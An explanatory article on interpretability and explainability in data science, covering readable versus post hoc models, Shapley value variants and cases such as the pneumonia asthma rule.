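# Interpretability in data science: explaining the model, explaining the result, and explaining to whom

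## What does interpretability mean in data science?

In data science, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a predictive model or its results. The term covers both how a model turns inputs into outputs and what a result means for the problem that prompted the analysis. A bank's statistician usually asks about the model, while a loan officer meeting with an applicant is more likely to ask about the result.

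### Models, features and predictions

A predictive model is a rule that takes known facts about a case and returns an estimate of something unknown. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a lender who uses an applicant's debt history and occupation to predict whether the applicant will repay or default. Each input variable is called a feature, and the model's output is called a prediction.

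The lender gets the rule from past loans whose outcome it already knows, the training data. An analyst picks a family of candidate rules, for instance all decision trees up to a certain size, and a loss function ℓ, which puts a number on how far a prediction lies from the truth. A computer then searches the family for the rule h with the smallest average loss over the n past loans:

average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

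Here x₁ stands for the features of the first past applicant and y₁ for what that applicant later did. This procedure requires only that the chosen rule have small errors, not that it make sense to anybody.

Newton's law of gravity is a model with one adjustable number, and a physicist can work out much of its behaviour by looking at it. A deep neural network can have millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its owner can often read every parameter, but people still call it a black box because reading them does not help explain its behaviour. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, compare this to a computer's pseudo-random number generator, whose next output anyone could in principle calculate from the code but nobody can foresee in practice. Other models are black boxes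 because the companies that own them do not let outsiders inspect them.

### Kinds of explanation

One way to avoid the black box is to build a model that people can read. Suppose a lender uses this scoring rule, with invented numbers, where income and debt are in thousands of dollars:

score = 50 + 0.5 × income − 0.4 × debt − 10 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. An applicant with an income of $40,000, debts of $15,000 and one missed payment scores 50 + 20 − 6 − 10 = 54, so the lender rejects the application. This is a linear model. The sign of each coefficient shows the direction of a feature's influence, and its size shows the strength. However, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warn that coefficients are not a good guide to each feature's contribution when the features are correlated, as income and debt may well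 be. The model is also sparse, meaning it leaves out nearly everything the lender could have included.

A short decision tree can be read as a series of yes-or-no questions. In a tree for loan applications, the first question might be whether the applicant has missed more than two payments. If so, the lender refuses the loan. If not, the next question is whether the applicant's debts exceed half of their income. Linear models and decision trees both become harder to read as they grow. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, points out that a linear model with many non-zero coefficients is unwieldy and that a deep tree takes time to parse.

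The alternative is post hoc explanation, which means training whichever model predicts best and then explaining it. A common example is a partial dependence plot, which could show how the predicted chance of default changes, on average, as income rises. Drawing one requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so the method also works on a black box.

The choice between readable models and post hoc explanation depends partly on the problem. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) recommends readable models where the underlying relationship is fairly simple, and post hoc methods where only an intricate model predicts well enough. Readable models are not necessarily less accurate, however. Sankaran cites work in which decision trees matched black-box algorithms at predicting whether offenders would reoffend. Post hoc explanations have the drawback of simplifying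 the model. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) repeats computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that an explanation matching a black box in every respect would be the same function, so nobody would need the original.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the model as a whole ("across all applicants, missed payments lower the score"). A local explanation deals with a single prediction, such as why this applicant scored 54. Local explanations come in several forms, and the refused applicant could receive any of these:

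- **Feature attribution** gives each feature a number for its share in the prediction. Here income added 20 points, debt took away 6 and the missed payment took away 10. For a black box the arithmetic is harder, and analysts often use SHAP, software built on Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be revealed.
- **A counterfactual explanation** describes a change that would have altered the outcome. With no missed payment the score would have been 64, and the lender would have approved the loan. An extra $12,000 of income would also have been enough, so one refusal can have several correct counterfactuals.
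- **Example-based explanation** points to other cases: "the four past applicants most like you all defaulted within a year." A variant picks out the past loans that most influenced the model during training.

These forms give different information even about the same score. An attribution identifies which features mattered but may not show how the model used them. Leblanc quotes a comparison with an estate agent who tells a client only that the price of a house came from the roof and the backyard. Attributions also depend on meaningful features. Leblanc counts income and postal code as features but not a single pixel of a photograph, since a doctor learns nothing from knowing that pixel 4,012 contributed 0.3 to a diagnosis.

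This way of sorting explanations is fairly settled. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, has separate headings for inherently interpretable components and post hoc methods. It divides the post hoc methods into local and global, and lists examples as one form an explanation can take.

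### Two senses, and too many names for them

Everything in the list above describes the scoring rule. Algorithmic interpretability is how well a given person can understand how a model maps its inputs to its outputs. The linear score does well by this measure because the loan officer can see that a missed payment lowers the score by 10 points. Domain interpretability is how well a given person can understand what a model's result means for the problem at hand, in the terms of that field. The officer can't tell from the formula whether missed payments signal a household that has borrowed too much or one that had a bad month and has since recovered, or whether a smaller loan would be safe. Answering those questions requires some knowledge of lending.

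Many authors draw roughly this distinction but disagree on what to call its two halves. Gambhir and colleagues, writing for physicists, use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting it to scientific knowledge. *AI RMF 1.0*, a framework for managing the risks of AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reverses these terms. It uses "explainability" for the mechanisms behind a system's operation and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output in light of the system's purpose.

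*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), the report behind NIST's choice, illustrates the distinction with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's internal programming detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. A physicist who followed Gambhir and colleagues would have to swap the labels, so if the physicist and a NIST official both asked a supplier for an "interpretable" model, they would be asking for different things.

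Other authors divide the subject differently. Leblanc calls a model interpretable if a person can understand its decision process from the model alone, and uses explainability for the methods that produce explanations of it. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between understanding a model's internal mechanics and receiving an after-the-fact reason for one output. Under these definitions, both terms concern the algorithm, and there is no separate term for what the result means for the problem.

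Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a survey of 58 earlier papers, quote three conflicting definitions and propose their own. They define explainability as providing insights to an audience that needs them, and interpretability as the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience knows about its field. Many authors don't distinguish between the terms. Mumuni and Mumuni describe a difference but say they will use the words interchangeably, as is common in the literature. Broniatowski reports the same habit in computer science, and Gambhir and colleagues report it in physics.

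Standardisation has not yet ended the confusion. The ISO/IEC specification came out in September 2025, but the physics review and the credibility paper, both from 2026, still give "explainability" different meanings.

The term "algorithmic interpretability" is sometimes used elsewhere. Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, use it for how understandable a specific algorithm is to a particular human, which is close to the sense above. But the pair "algorithmic" and "domain" interpretability is a convenience, not a standard. Readers who find "interpretable" or "explainable" in a paper, contract or regulation have to look for the author's definition or, if there isn't one, work out from context whether the word refers to the model or the problem.

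### Where explanation comes in a data project

Data scientists have no single agreed list of the stages of a project. *Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle* (2025) notes this before adopting a list of five, and Rewolinski and Yu (2025) list six in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*. But most projects go through something like problem, data, model, analysis and report. According to Murdoch and colleagues, interpretation happens mainly at the modelling stage, when the analyst decides whether to use a readable model, and at the analysis stage, when the analyst applies post hoc methods to a finished model. The problem, the data and the audience determine which methods are suitable.

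Rewolinski and Yu follow a medical project from start to finish, and it shows how much happens outside those two stages. Its goal was to identify children with head injuries who could safely go without a CT scan. Scans find the dangerous injuries, but only about 5% of scans find any injury, and one estimate is that radiation causes one cancer for every 313 head scans of children. Doctors also had to decide which mistake was worse, and they chose a missed injury because the child could die. A model's error rate means little to a hospital until someone has made that judgement.

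Staff at 25 emergency departments filled in a standard form for each child. The forms had gaps and contradictions, and somebody had to decide how to handle them. To test how much those decisions matter, Rewolinski and Yu gave the raw data, covering more than 43,000 patients, to a graduate class with the same instructions for everyone. They then applied one published decision rule to the datasets cleaned by 19 students. The rate of missed injuries ranged from 0.05% to 0.38%, depending on who had cleaned the data. Because the rule was the same each time, even a perfect explanation of it would not have shown that its apparent safety could vary more than sevenfold.

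At the modelling stage, the medical team chose a decision tree with only a few steps. Rewolinski and Yu generally favour combining several models, which tends to make predictions more stable, but they accept a single tree here because emergency doctors have to apply it quickly and explain it to patients.

Analysis includes checking the explanations extracted from the model. Rewolinski and Yu suggest showing experts in the field some fake results alongside the real ones to see whether the experts can tell which findings make sense. If the analysis does not answer the original question, the analyst revises the problem, the data or the model, perhaps several times.

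Reporting is the last step. Rewolinski and Yu advise analysts to explain what a result means even when it seems obvious to them, because readers may know nothing about the project. The medical team published its rule in a journal and released the data, documentation and blank forms, but not the code for cleaning the data or fitting the model. Without that code, an outside analyst will find it hard to judge the choices that went into the tree, even though a doctor can follow every branch of it.

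## How does explaining a model differ from explaining what its result means?

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. They hoped hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer for people who are not very ill. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the researchers tried several kinds of model, including one that produced readable if-then rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

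Anyone can understand that rule, but it makes no medical sense, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Even so, it described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the care that was keeping them alive.

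The rule's algorithmic interpretability was about as high as it could be, but its domain interpretability was poor until somebody brought in a fact about how hospitals treat asthmatics. The model could not have contained that fact. Caruana and colleagues list the 46 features in one of the study's datasets, and none records what treatment a patient received.

### What the researchers did about it

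The most accurate models in the study were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues compare models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset the neural network reached 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability.

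The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. They assumed that the network had picked up the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without any asthmatics. But they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that they couldn't see. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, for instance, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had the asthma problem as well, but they could fix it by changing one weight.

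They were probably right to worry. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on 9,847 patients from the study and tested it on another 4,352. It has this form:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

Here b is a baseline, each f is a curve for one feature, and each g is a heat map for a pair of features. An analyst can look at every piece separately. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^−total) converts the total to a probability. A patient with a total of −2.2 has about a 10% risk of death. A very high fever adds roughly one point, which raises the risk to about 23%.

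This model scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) or a random forest (0.846), which averages many decision trees. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause for the last two, but wanted further investigation before changing those terms. In a 2017 conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (AAAS), Caruana says the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody noticed in the 1990s because the rule-learning system happened not to produce a rule about it.

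Other parts of the model are just as easy to read but still unexplained. The curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and the second might mean that doctors treat the very old differently. Either jump could also be an accident of the data.

Sometimes an expert can supply the meaning straight away. Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It gave one patient a 93% chance of returning, and the six factors that contributed most to that prediction were all drugs, including two used against cancer, one that relieves nausea from chemotherapy and two steroids. Most people would see only a list of names, but a doctor can infer that the patient is having aggressive chemotherapy and that the cancer may not be responding. The model only associates high doses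 of these drugs with readmission.

### Predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy

Murdoch and colleagues offer a framework for working out where an explanation goes wrong. It has three standards:

- **Predictive accuracy** is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Errors enter when the analyst fits the model, and the usual check is to try it on cases it has not seen. A good average is not enough, because the errors may fall mostly on one group of people. The predictions should also stay much the same if the analyst trains on a slightly smaller sample.
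- **Descriptive accuracy**, or faithfulness, is how well the explanation captures what the model has learned. Errors enter when somebody extracts an explanation from the finished model. A short list of rules leaves little room for them, but a deep neural network leaves a lot.
- **Relevancy** is whether the explanation gives a particular audience insight into its chosen problem. Murdoch and colleagues give the example of a genomics model, where a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different explanation. The explanations should still be consistent with one another.

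The two kinds of accuracy can conflict, since a model complex enough to predict well may be hard to describe faithfully. Post hoc explanation doesn't change predictive accuracy because the model is already finished. Which kind of accuracy matters more depends partly on relevancy. An auditor checking a model for discrimination needs a faithful description above all, while an engineer using explanations to find better features mainly wants better predictions.

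A model that people can inspect doesn't always predict less accurately. Murdoch and colleagues describe a model for predicting strokes, based on 12,586 patients, that used only seven if-then statements and predicted about as well as competing models. In the pneumonia study, researchers in the 1990s accepted lower accuracy to get a model they could inspect, but the 2015 model could be inspected with no loss of accuracy.

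The asthma term does well on both kinds of accuracy. The 2015 model predicted deaths well among patients it had not seen, and the asthma curve shows exactly how the model uses asthma because the curve is part of the model. The test could not expose the problem because the test patients had received the same sort of care as the training patients. Deleting the asthma term would probably have made the model look slightly worse on that test.

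So the fault arose before anyone fitted a model. The researchers wanted to know what would happen to patients if they stayed at home, but the records described asthmatics who had been through intensive care. Murdoch and colleagues warn that such a mismatch between the data and the population of interest will carry through into the model.

Whether the asthma term is a problem depends on what the model is used for. A hospital can keep the term when forecasting deaths under its present practices, but a doctor deciding whom to admit can't rely on it, even though the model and the explanation are the same.

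Relevancy is the loosest of the three standards. Murdoch and colleagues present the pneumonia case as a success because reading the model let the researchers find and correct a dangerous error. By their definition, the asthma term was therefore relevant to the doctors, but the insight it gave them was into a flaw in the model. Treating it as an insight into pneumonia would have been a serious mistake, and the definition does not distinguish between these two kinds of insight. Drawing conclusions about the phenomenon from a model requires further assumptions about how the data arose.

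### Structure and scientific content

Gambhir and colleagues distinguish more sharply between explaining a model and explaining what its result means. They use "interpretability" to mean algorithmic interpretability, for which a rough idea of how a model's outputs depend on its inputs and parameters can be enough. This kind of interpretability has little to do with the data. For example, Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant were 1.

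What they call explainability is close to domain interpretability, but they define it only for a model that somebody has already interpreted. Nobody can judge explainability from the model alone, because that requires outside knowledge for comparison.

A model could in principle have both properties, either one or neither. The review's examples are as follows:

| Algorithmic interpretability | Domain interpretability | Examples | Reason |
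|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Newtonian gravity, general relativity, perhaps short decision trees | The parameters have a known meaning and a clear effect on the output |
| High | Low | Visual patterns detected by a layer of an image-recognition network | Researchers can inspect the patterns but often can't relate them to physics |
| Low | High | Strictly none; the nearest cases are extremely long calculations in particle physics and fast imitations of simulations | Physicists always understand some part of the model's structure or behaviour |
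| Low | Low | Proprietary language models | Users have no access to the model |

Long before machine learning, physicists had models that they understood but whose results they couldn't explain. For example, astronomers describe how dark matter is distributed around galaxies with short formulas whose parameters they fit to simulations. They know exactly how each parameter changes the distribution, but they can't explain why the distribution has that shape.

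The asthma rule also belongs in the second row, at least for a reader who knows nothing about intensive care. The rule is simpler than the short decision trees and simple linear models that Gambhir and colleagues tentatively place in the first row, which is a reason to be careful with that placement. A small model is easier to read, but the reader still has to know what its parts correspond to.

In their review, Gambhir and colleagues argue that domain interpretability does not exist without algorithmic interpretability, because a scientist has to identify some component or behaviour of the model before relating it to what the field already knows.

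Explainability may need only a little interpretability. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of a calculation of the strong nuclear force carried to ten successive levels of correction. The integrals are nearly impossible, but a physicist can still recognise how the answer changes with the strength of the force. Elsewhere they say that measuring that strength precisely needs explainability but not interpretability. This fits their main claim only if "some" interpretability can mean very little.

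### Can someone understand a result without knowing how it was computed?

The best case that someone can understand a model's result without knowing how the model reached it comes from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. Reliabilists are mainly concerned with whether to believe a result rather than what it means. But if doctors can properly trust and use a result without knowing the model's workings, it is hard to see why they would need that knowledge to understand the result.

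Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, imagine a black-box system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. They argue that medical staff are justified in trusting a dose if the system is reliable, and that evidence of its reliability can come from outside the algorithm. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, and check whether the results are an artefact of the model's assumptions. Staff can also look at the record of earlier uses and ask experts to assess it. Doctors already take responsibility for MRI scans even though they can't fully explain how the scanner works.

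Durán and Jongsma also doubt the value of explaining black boxes. A post hoc explanation usually comes from a second algorithm, and a user who can't check the first probably can't check the second. Doctors shown a heatmap may then believe, without good grounds, that they understand the model. This objection to post hoc explanation is fair, but it has less force against readable models, since the researchers could read the asthma rule without a second algorithm.

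Their most useful point about meaning is that a doctor must be able to explain to the patient what the recommended treatments involve, but need not be able to explain the algorithm. Suppose a system warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups are putting safety first, and a fuller explanation of the algorithm would not settle which course to take.

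In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) traces a similar argument back to the philosopher Alex John London, who pointed out in 2019 that medicine often relies on drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribe these drugs because clinical trials show that they work, and London would hold algorithms to the same standard.

Grote thinks the comparison with drugs is too generous. A drug tested in one hospital will usually work in another, but a model may fail in a hospital that has different patients or cameras. One system for detecting eye disease outperformed specialists during training, then could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand where the lighting was poor. Grote also cites a study of models that scored well at diagnosing Covid-19 from chest X-rays, though many relied on things like text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.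 A doctor who read the result "Covid-19" would have misunderstood what the model had detected.

A reliabilist can reply that nobody had validated those models properly. That may be true, but Grote also objects that Durán and Jongsma do not specify what proper validation would be. Their formal definition requires only that a reliable system be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable one that succeeds by luck. Grote points out that this is a low bar if the alternative is very bad.

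Durán has since made it clearer that a good test score is not enough. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to separate identity photos of criminals from those of non-criminals. Its AUC was 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the original photos. Durán holds that, however well the network sorts photos, nobody is justified in believing on the basis of facial features that a person is a criminal. A list of the features it used would not change that. Knowledge from outside the algorithm rules the conclusion out, much as with the asthma rule.

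Physicists often train a neural network, known as a surrogate, to imitate a slow simulation because the network runs much faster. This black box can seem well understood even if they have no idea how it works inside, because they know the physics of the original simulation and test the surrogate under different conditions to find out where it fails. Gambhir and colleagues count this testing as partial interpretation.

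Gambhir and colleagues treat AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, in a similar way. They list it among the models that are hard to interpret, but note that its designers built in the fact that parts sitting close together in a protein tend to have related histories of mutation. This fact helps explain AlphaFold's predictions, and they argue that nobody could mention it without having interpreted some of the model's structure.

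This reply saves their claim by making it much weaker. If testing how a model responds to different inputs counts as interpreting it, almost anyone who has validated a model has interpreted it to some degree, and reliabilists needn't object to that. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2019), which introduced Durán's theory, defines a process as opaque to a person who does not know all of its relevant elements, so a person can know quite a lot about a process that is still opaque to them. Durán and Jongsma even add transparency to their list of evidence for reliability. At one point they call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the theory does not require it.

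The remaining disagreement is about how much a user needs to know. The pneumonia case suggests that users don't strictly need to know how the model computes its result, but they do need to know what it predicts, for which patients and under what conditions. Somebody who knew how hospitals treated asthmatics could have worked out that "low risk" meant "low risk with the usual care" without seeing any part of the model. In practice, though, the researchers noticed the problem because of a readable rule, and the similar pattern for chest pain went unnoticed for about twenty years because nobody had a readable version of it.

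### Putting explanations in the terms of the field

An explanation can help people connect a model with their field only if they recognise the words in it. *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) calls an explanation a "quasi-explanation" if it relies on terms foreign to the field, such as distances, weights and hidden layers. A data scientist may find such an explanation helpful, but a doctor will probably still see the model as a black box.

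Durán describes a case where both kinds of explanation are possible. Researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might treat Covid-19, and it identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Listing the variables and function calls that led to this result would explain the model. A diagram in which baricitinib blocks a protein associated with the virus's entry into cells would explain what the result means and, unlike the list, give a biologist something to check against other knowledge.

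Explanations of a model are often hard to understand because analysts change the data before the model uses it. Many models accept only numbers, so an analyst might use one-hot encoding, which replaces "occupation: teacher" with a column for each occupation, containing 1 for teacher and 0 for nurse, driver and the rest. An attribution may then show a teacher that "occupation is nurse: 0" lowered the score by two points. Analysts also often rescale numbers by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the average income is $50,000 and the standard deviation is $20,000, an income of $40,000 becomes −0.5, which means nothing to the person who earns it.

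Missing values cause similar confusion. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of 0, because hospitals entered 0 if nobody measured the heart rate or if it was assumed to be normal. No patients had a recorded rate between 40 and 120 beats a minute, so the flat curve in that range doesn't show that differences there don't matter. Caruana and colleagues found this out because the curve looked odd.

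The coefficients of a linear model also depend on the units, so they can be a misleading guide to which attribute matters more. Suppose a model classifies objects by adding 5 × length in metres to 1 × weight in kilograms. Length seems more important. If the analyst measures length in decimetres instead, its coefficient becomes 0.5 and weight seems more important, although every object gets the same classification. Kovalerchuk and colleagues use an example like this to argue that linear models are often less interpretable than people assume. They add that a sum of unlike quantities, such as blood pressure and temperature, has no medical meaning.

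They are right about comparing raw coefficients, but their argument doesn't apply to every explanation of a linear model. In the lender's scoring rule, income of $40,000 added 20 points. If the lender counted income in dollars rather than thousands, the coefficient would fall from 0.5 to 0.0005, but income would still add 20 points. Changing an input's units doesn't change its contribution to the total, which is measured in credit score points that mean something to a lender.

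Kovalerchuk and colleagues would rather replace the linear formula with a set of rules, each covering a range of values in ordinary units, and show the user only the rule for the case at hand. However, approximating one short formula may take many rules.

In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue that models are "only as interpretable as their features". They base this on projects in five fields, including one with social workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A linear model with more than 400 features gave the social workers a risk score from 1 to 20. The features, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE", were chosen by hand and written in English, but they still caused most of the confusion.

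Zytek and colleagues recommend keeping two versions of the features, one prepared for the model and one for the people who use it. For the second version, analysts reverse the encoding and scaling, so that users see "occupation: teacher" and an income in dollars. In a linear model this costs nothing in faithfulness, since the analyst can simply add up the points from all the occupation columns. Other changes go beyond reversal:

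- **Meaningful groups:** The social workers relied on age groups such as infant, toddler and teenager, which are easier to reason about than bands of equal width.
- **Marked gaps:** Engineers monitoring satellites wanted to know which values were real measurements and which the software had filled in.
- **Links to the original data:** For doctors predicting complications after heart surgery, the full pulse signal was often more useful than the average pulse.
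- **Broader concepts:** In online courses, hours of video watched and homework attempts can be combined into "participation".

These aims can conflict. "Participation" is easy to grasp, but a teacher can't tell from the word how much each activity counts. Zytek and colleagues also distinguish features that a user can trace to the raw data from those that a user could recalculate. "Test grade over time" clearly comes from test grades, but a user couldn't recalculate it without knowing whether it is, say, the slope of a trend line or the difference between the latest grade and the average.

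Images need a different approach because they may have no sensible features to return to. *Useful interpretability for real-world machine learning* (Singh, 2022) describes a method that calculates importance scores for a transformed version of the input, so the scores need not refer to individual pixels.

Using an expert's categories can make a model less accurate. When Caruana and colleagues replaced exact values such as age with ranges chosen by doctors, the AUC of their pneumonia model fell by about 0.01. But expertise can also help. Murdoch and colleagues describe a project to detect clouds over the Arctic, where clouds and ice look alike. After talking to climate scientists, the researchers designed three simple features that let a simple model detect clouds accurately.

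There is still little direct evidence about which features people find interpretable. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found that only 30 gave any definition or measure, and only one measured interpretability directly in a study with users. Zytek and colleagues base their own recommendations mostly on experience.

Familiar words are also not enough to explain a result. One expert in the child welfare project understood that two missing parental dates of birth had considerably lowered a family's risk score, but could not imagine why missing dates would protect a child.

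Kovalerchuk and colleagues call a model explainable if experts understand what it states and how to apply it, and explained only if the experts also accept it given what they know about the field. By that standard, the asthma rule was explainable from the beginning but never became explained, because the researchers had a good reason to reject it once they understood where it came from.

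## When does an explanation of a model tell us about the world?

When a feature attribution shows that blood pressure raised a patient's predicted risk of stroke, the doctor usually wants to know whether lowering the patient's blood pressure would help. Whether the attribution is evidence about that depends on how the analyst calculated it and what is known about where the data came from.

### Two versions of the Shapley value

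Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In data science the players are features, and the winnings are the gap between a model's prediction for one case and its average prediction. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/M!) × sum over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of features, S is the set of features that come before i in a given order, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The analyst reveals the features one at a time, notes how much the expected output changes when feature i is revealed, and averages that change over every possible order. With 20 features there are more than a million sets S, so software usually approximates the answer.

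For any given v, this is the only rule with four attractive properties. The shares add up to the total. Features that contribute equally to every set get equal shares, and a feature that never changes v gets nothing. Adding two games together adds their shares. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, stresses that this result takes v as given. A model can't run with blanks in its input, so the analyst has to decide how to fill in the unknown features.

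*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the two main ways of filling in unknown features. The interventional version breaks the link between known and unknown features by drawing the unknown ones from their usual range of values, whatever the known ones are. The observational version conditions on the known features and draws the unknown ones only from values that tend to occur alongside them.

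A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model's output is simply f = x₁. The dataset has another feature, x₂, which the model does not use. Both are standard normal, meaning that they follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0. The expected outputs are:

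| What the analyst knows | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the row for x₂. If we know that x₂ is 1, we should expect x₁ to be about 0.8. The observational version takes this into account, unlike the interventional version.

There are two possible orders. If x₁ comes first, it adds 1 and x₂ adds nothing, in either version. If x₂ comes first, it adds 0 in the interventional version, which leaves the full 1 for x₁. In the observational version x₂ adds 0.8 and leaves 0.2. Averaging over the two orders gives:

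- interventional: (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for x₁ and (0 + 0)/2 = 0 for x₂
- observational: (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 for x₁ and (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4 for x₂

An engineer who wants to know which inputs the model uses should choose the interventional values, because changing x₂ would not change the output. The observational values are better for someone who wants to know how much they can learn about the output from each feature. x₂ is quite useful for this, even though it is not an input.

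The two versions are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent, which is rare in real data. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a researcher who reports "the Shapley value" of a feature without naming the version has not reported a definite quantity. They also note that KernelSHAP, the general-purpose form of SHAP, uses the interventional version by default.

### True to the model or true to the data

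Researchers had disagreed about whether observational or interventional values were correct. Some thought it absurd that observational values could credit a feature the model ignores. Others pointed out that interventional values break the links between features, so the model is run on impossible cases, such as a person with a very large waist and a very low body weight. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the analyst wants to be "true to the model", which calls for interventional values, or "true to the data", which calls for observational values.

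Chen and colleagues' first demonstration uses US health survey records for 25,535 people. A linear model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference to predict who would die within five years, with an AUC of 0.772. They deliberately left body mass index out of the model, so its interventional value was zero. Its observational value was not zero, because body mass index is correlated with the features the model used. This reduced the other features' shares.

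Chen and colleagues suggest that observational values could help detect bias. If a bank removes a sensitive feature from its model, a large observational value for that feature would show that the model may still depend on it through other features. They concede that simply checking correlations would also work. Neither method can distinguish a model that reconstructs the sensitive feature from one that relies on a legitimate feature correlated with it.

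The mortality model also shows the risk of reading attributions as medical facts. In the fitted model, higher blood pressure and a larger waist both lower the predicted risk of death. Chen and colleagues report this without explaining it. One possibility is that serious illness often makes people lose weight. Whatever the reason, the result doesn't justify leaving high blood pressure untreated.

Chen and colleagues used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, as a case where being true to the model matters. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value. Then they set the top features, up to ten, to their average values one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking.

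This result was close to guaranteed. In a linear model, a feature's interventional value is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times its distance from the average. That is exactly how much the score changes when somebody sets the feature to its average. Still, the test shows that a refused applicant who relied on observational values might work hard to change something the lender's model ignores. It doesn't show that applicants who followed the interventional ranking would be more likely to repay, because Chen and colleagues measured only the model's output.

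Chen and colleagues make the case for being true to the data with an example from cancer research. They started with measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and picked 40 of the genes at random. They simulated each patient's drug response by adding random noise to the total activity of those 40 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. Then they fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from any correlated group. Ranking the genes by either kind of Shapley value identified the true genes more often than chance, but the observational ranking identified more of them at every cutoff.

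This happens because the lasso can keep the wrong gene from a correlated group. The right gene then has an interventional value of zero and drops to the bottom of the list. Observational values give the right gene some of the credit, but they also give credit to genes that do nothing, as they gave 0.4 to x₂ in the example above. That is tolerable in a list of candidates for laboratory tests, but a high rank alone does not show that a gene has an effect. The simulation also tested the method under favorable conditions, since the data included every gene that mattered and the genes' effects were additive.

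Chen and colleagues found that interventional values from an elastic net recovered the true genes about as well as observational values did. An elastic net is a linear model that spreads its coefficients across correlated features. Fitting it took seconds, whereas calculating the observational values took six hours on a laptop.

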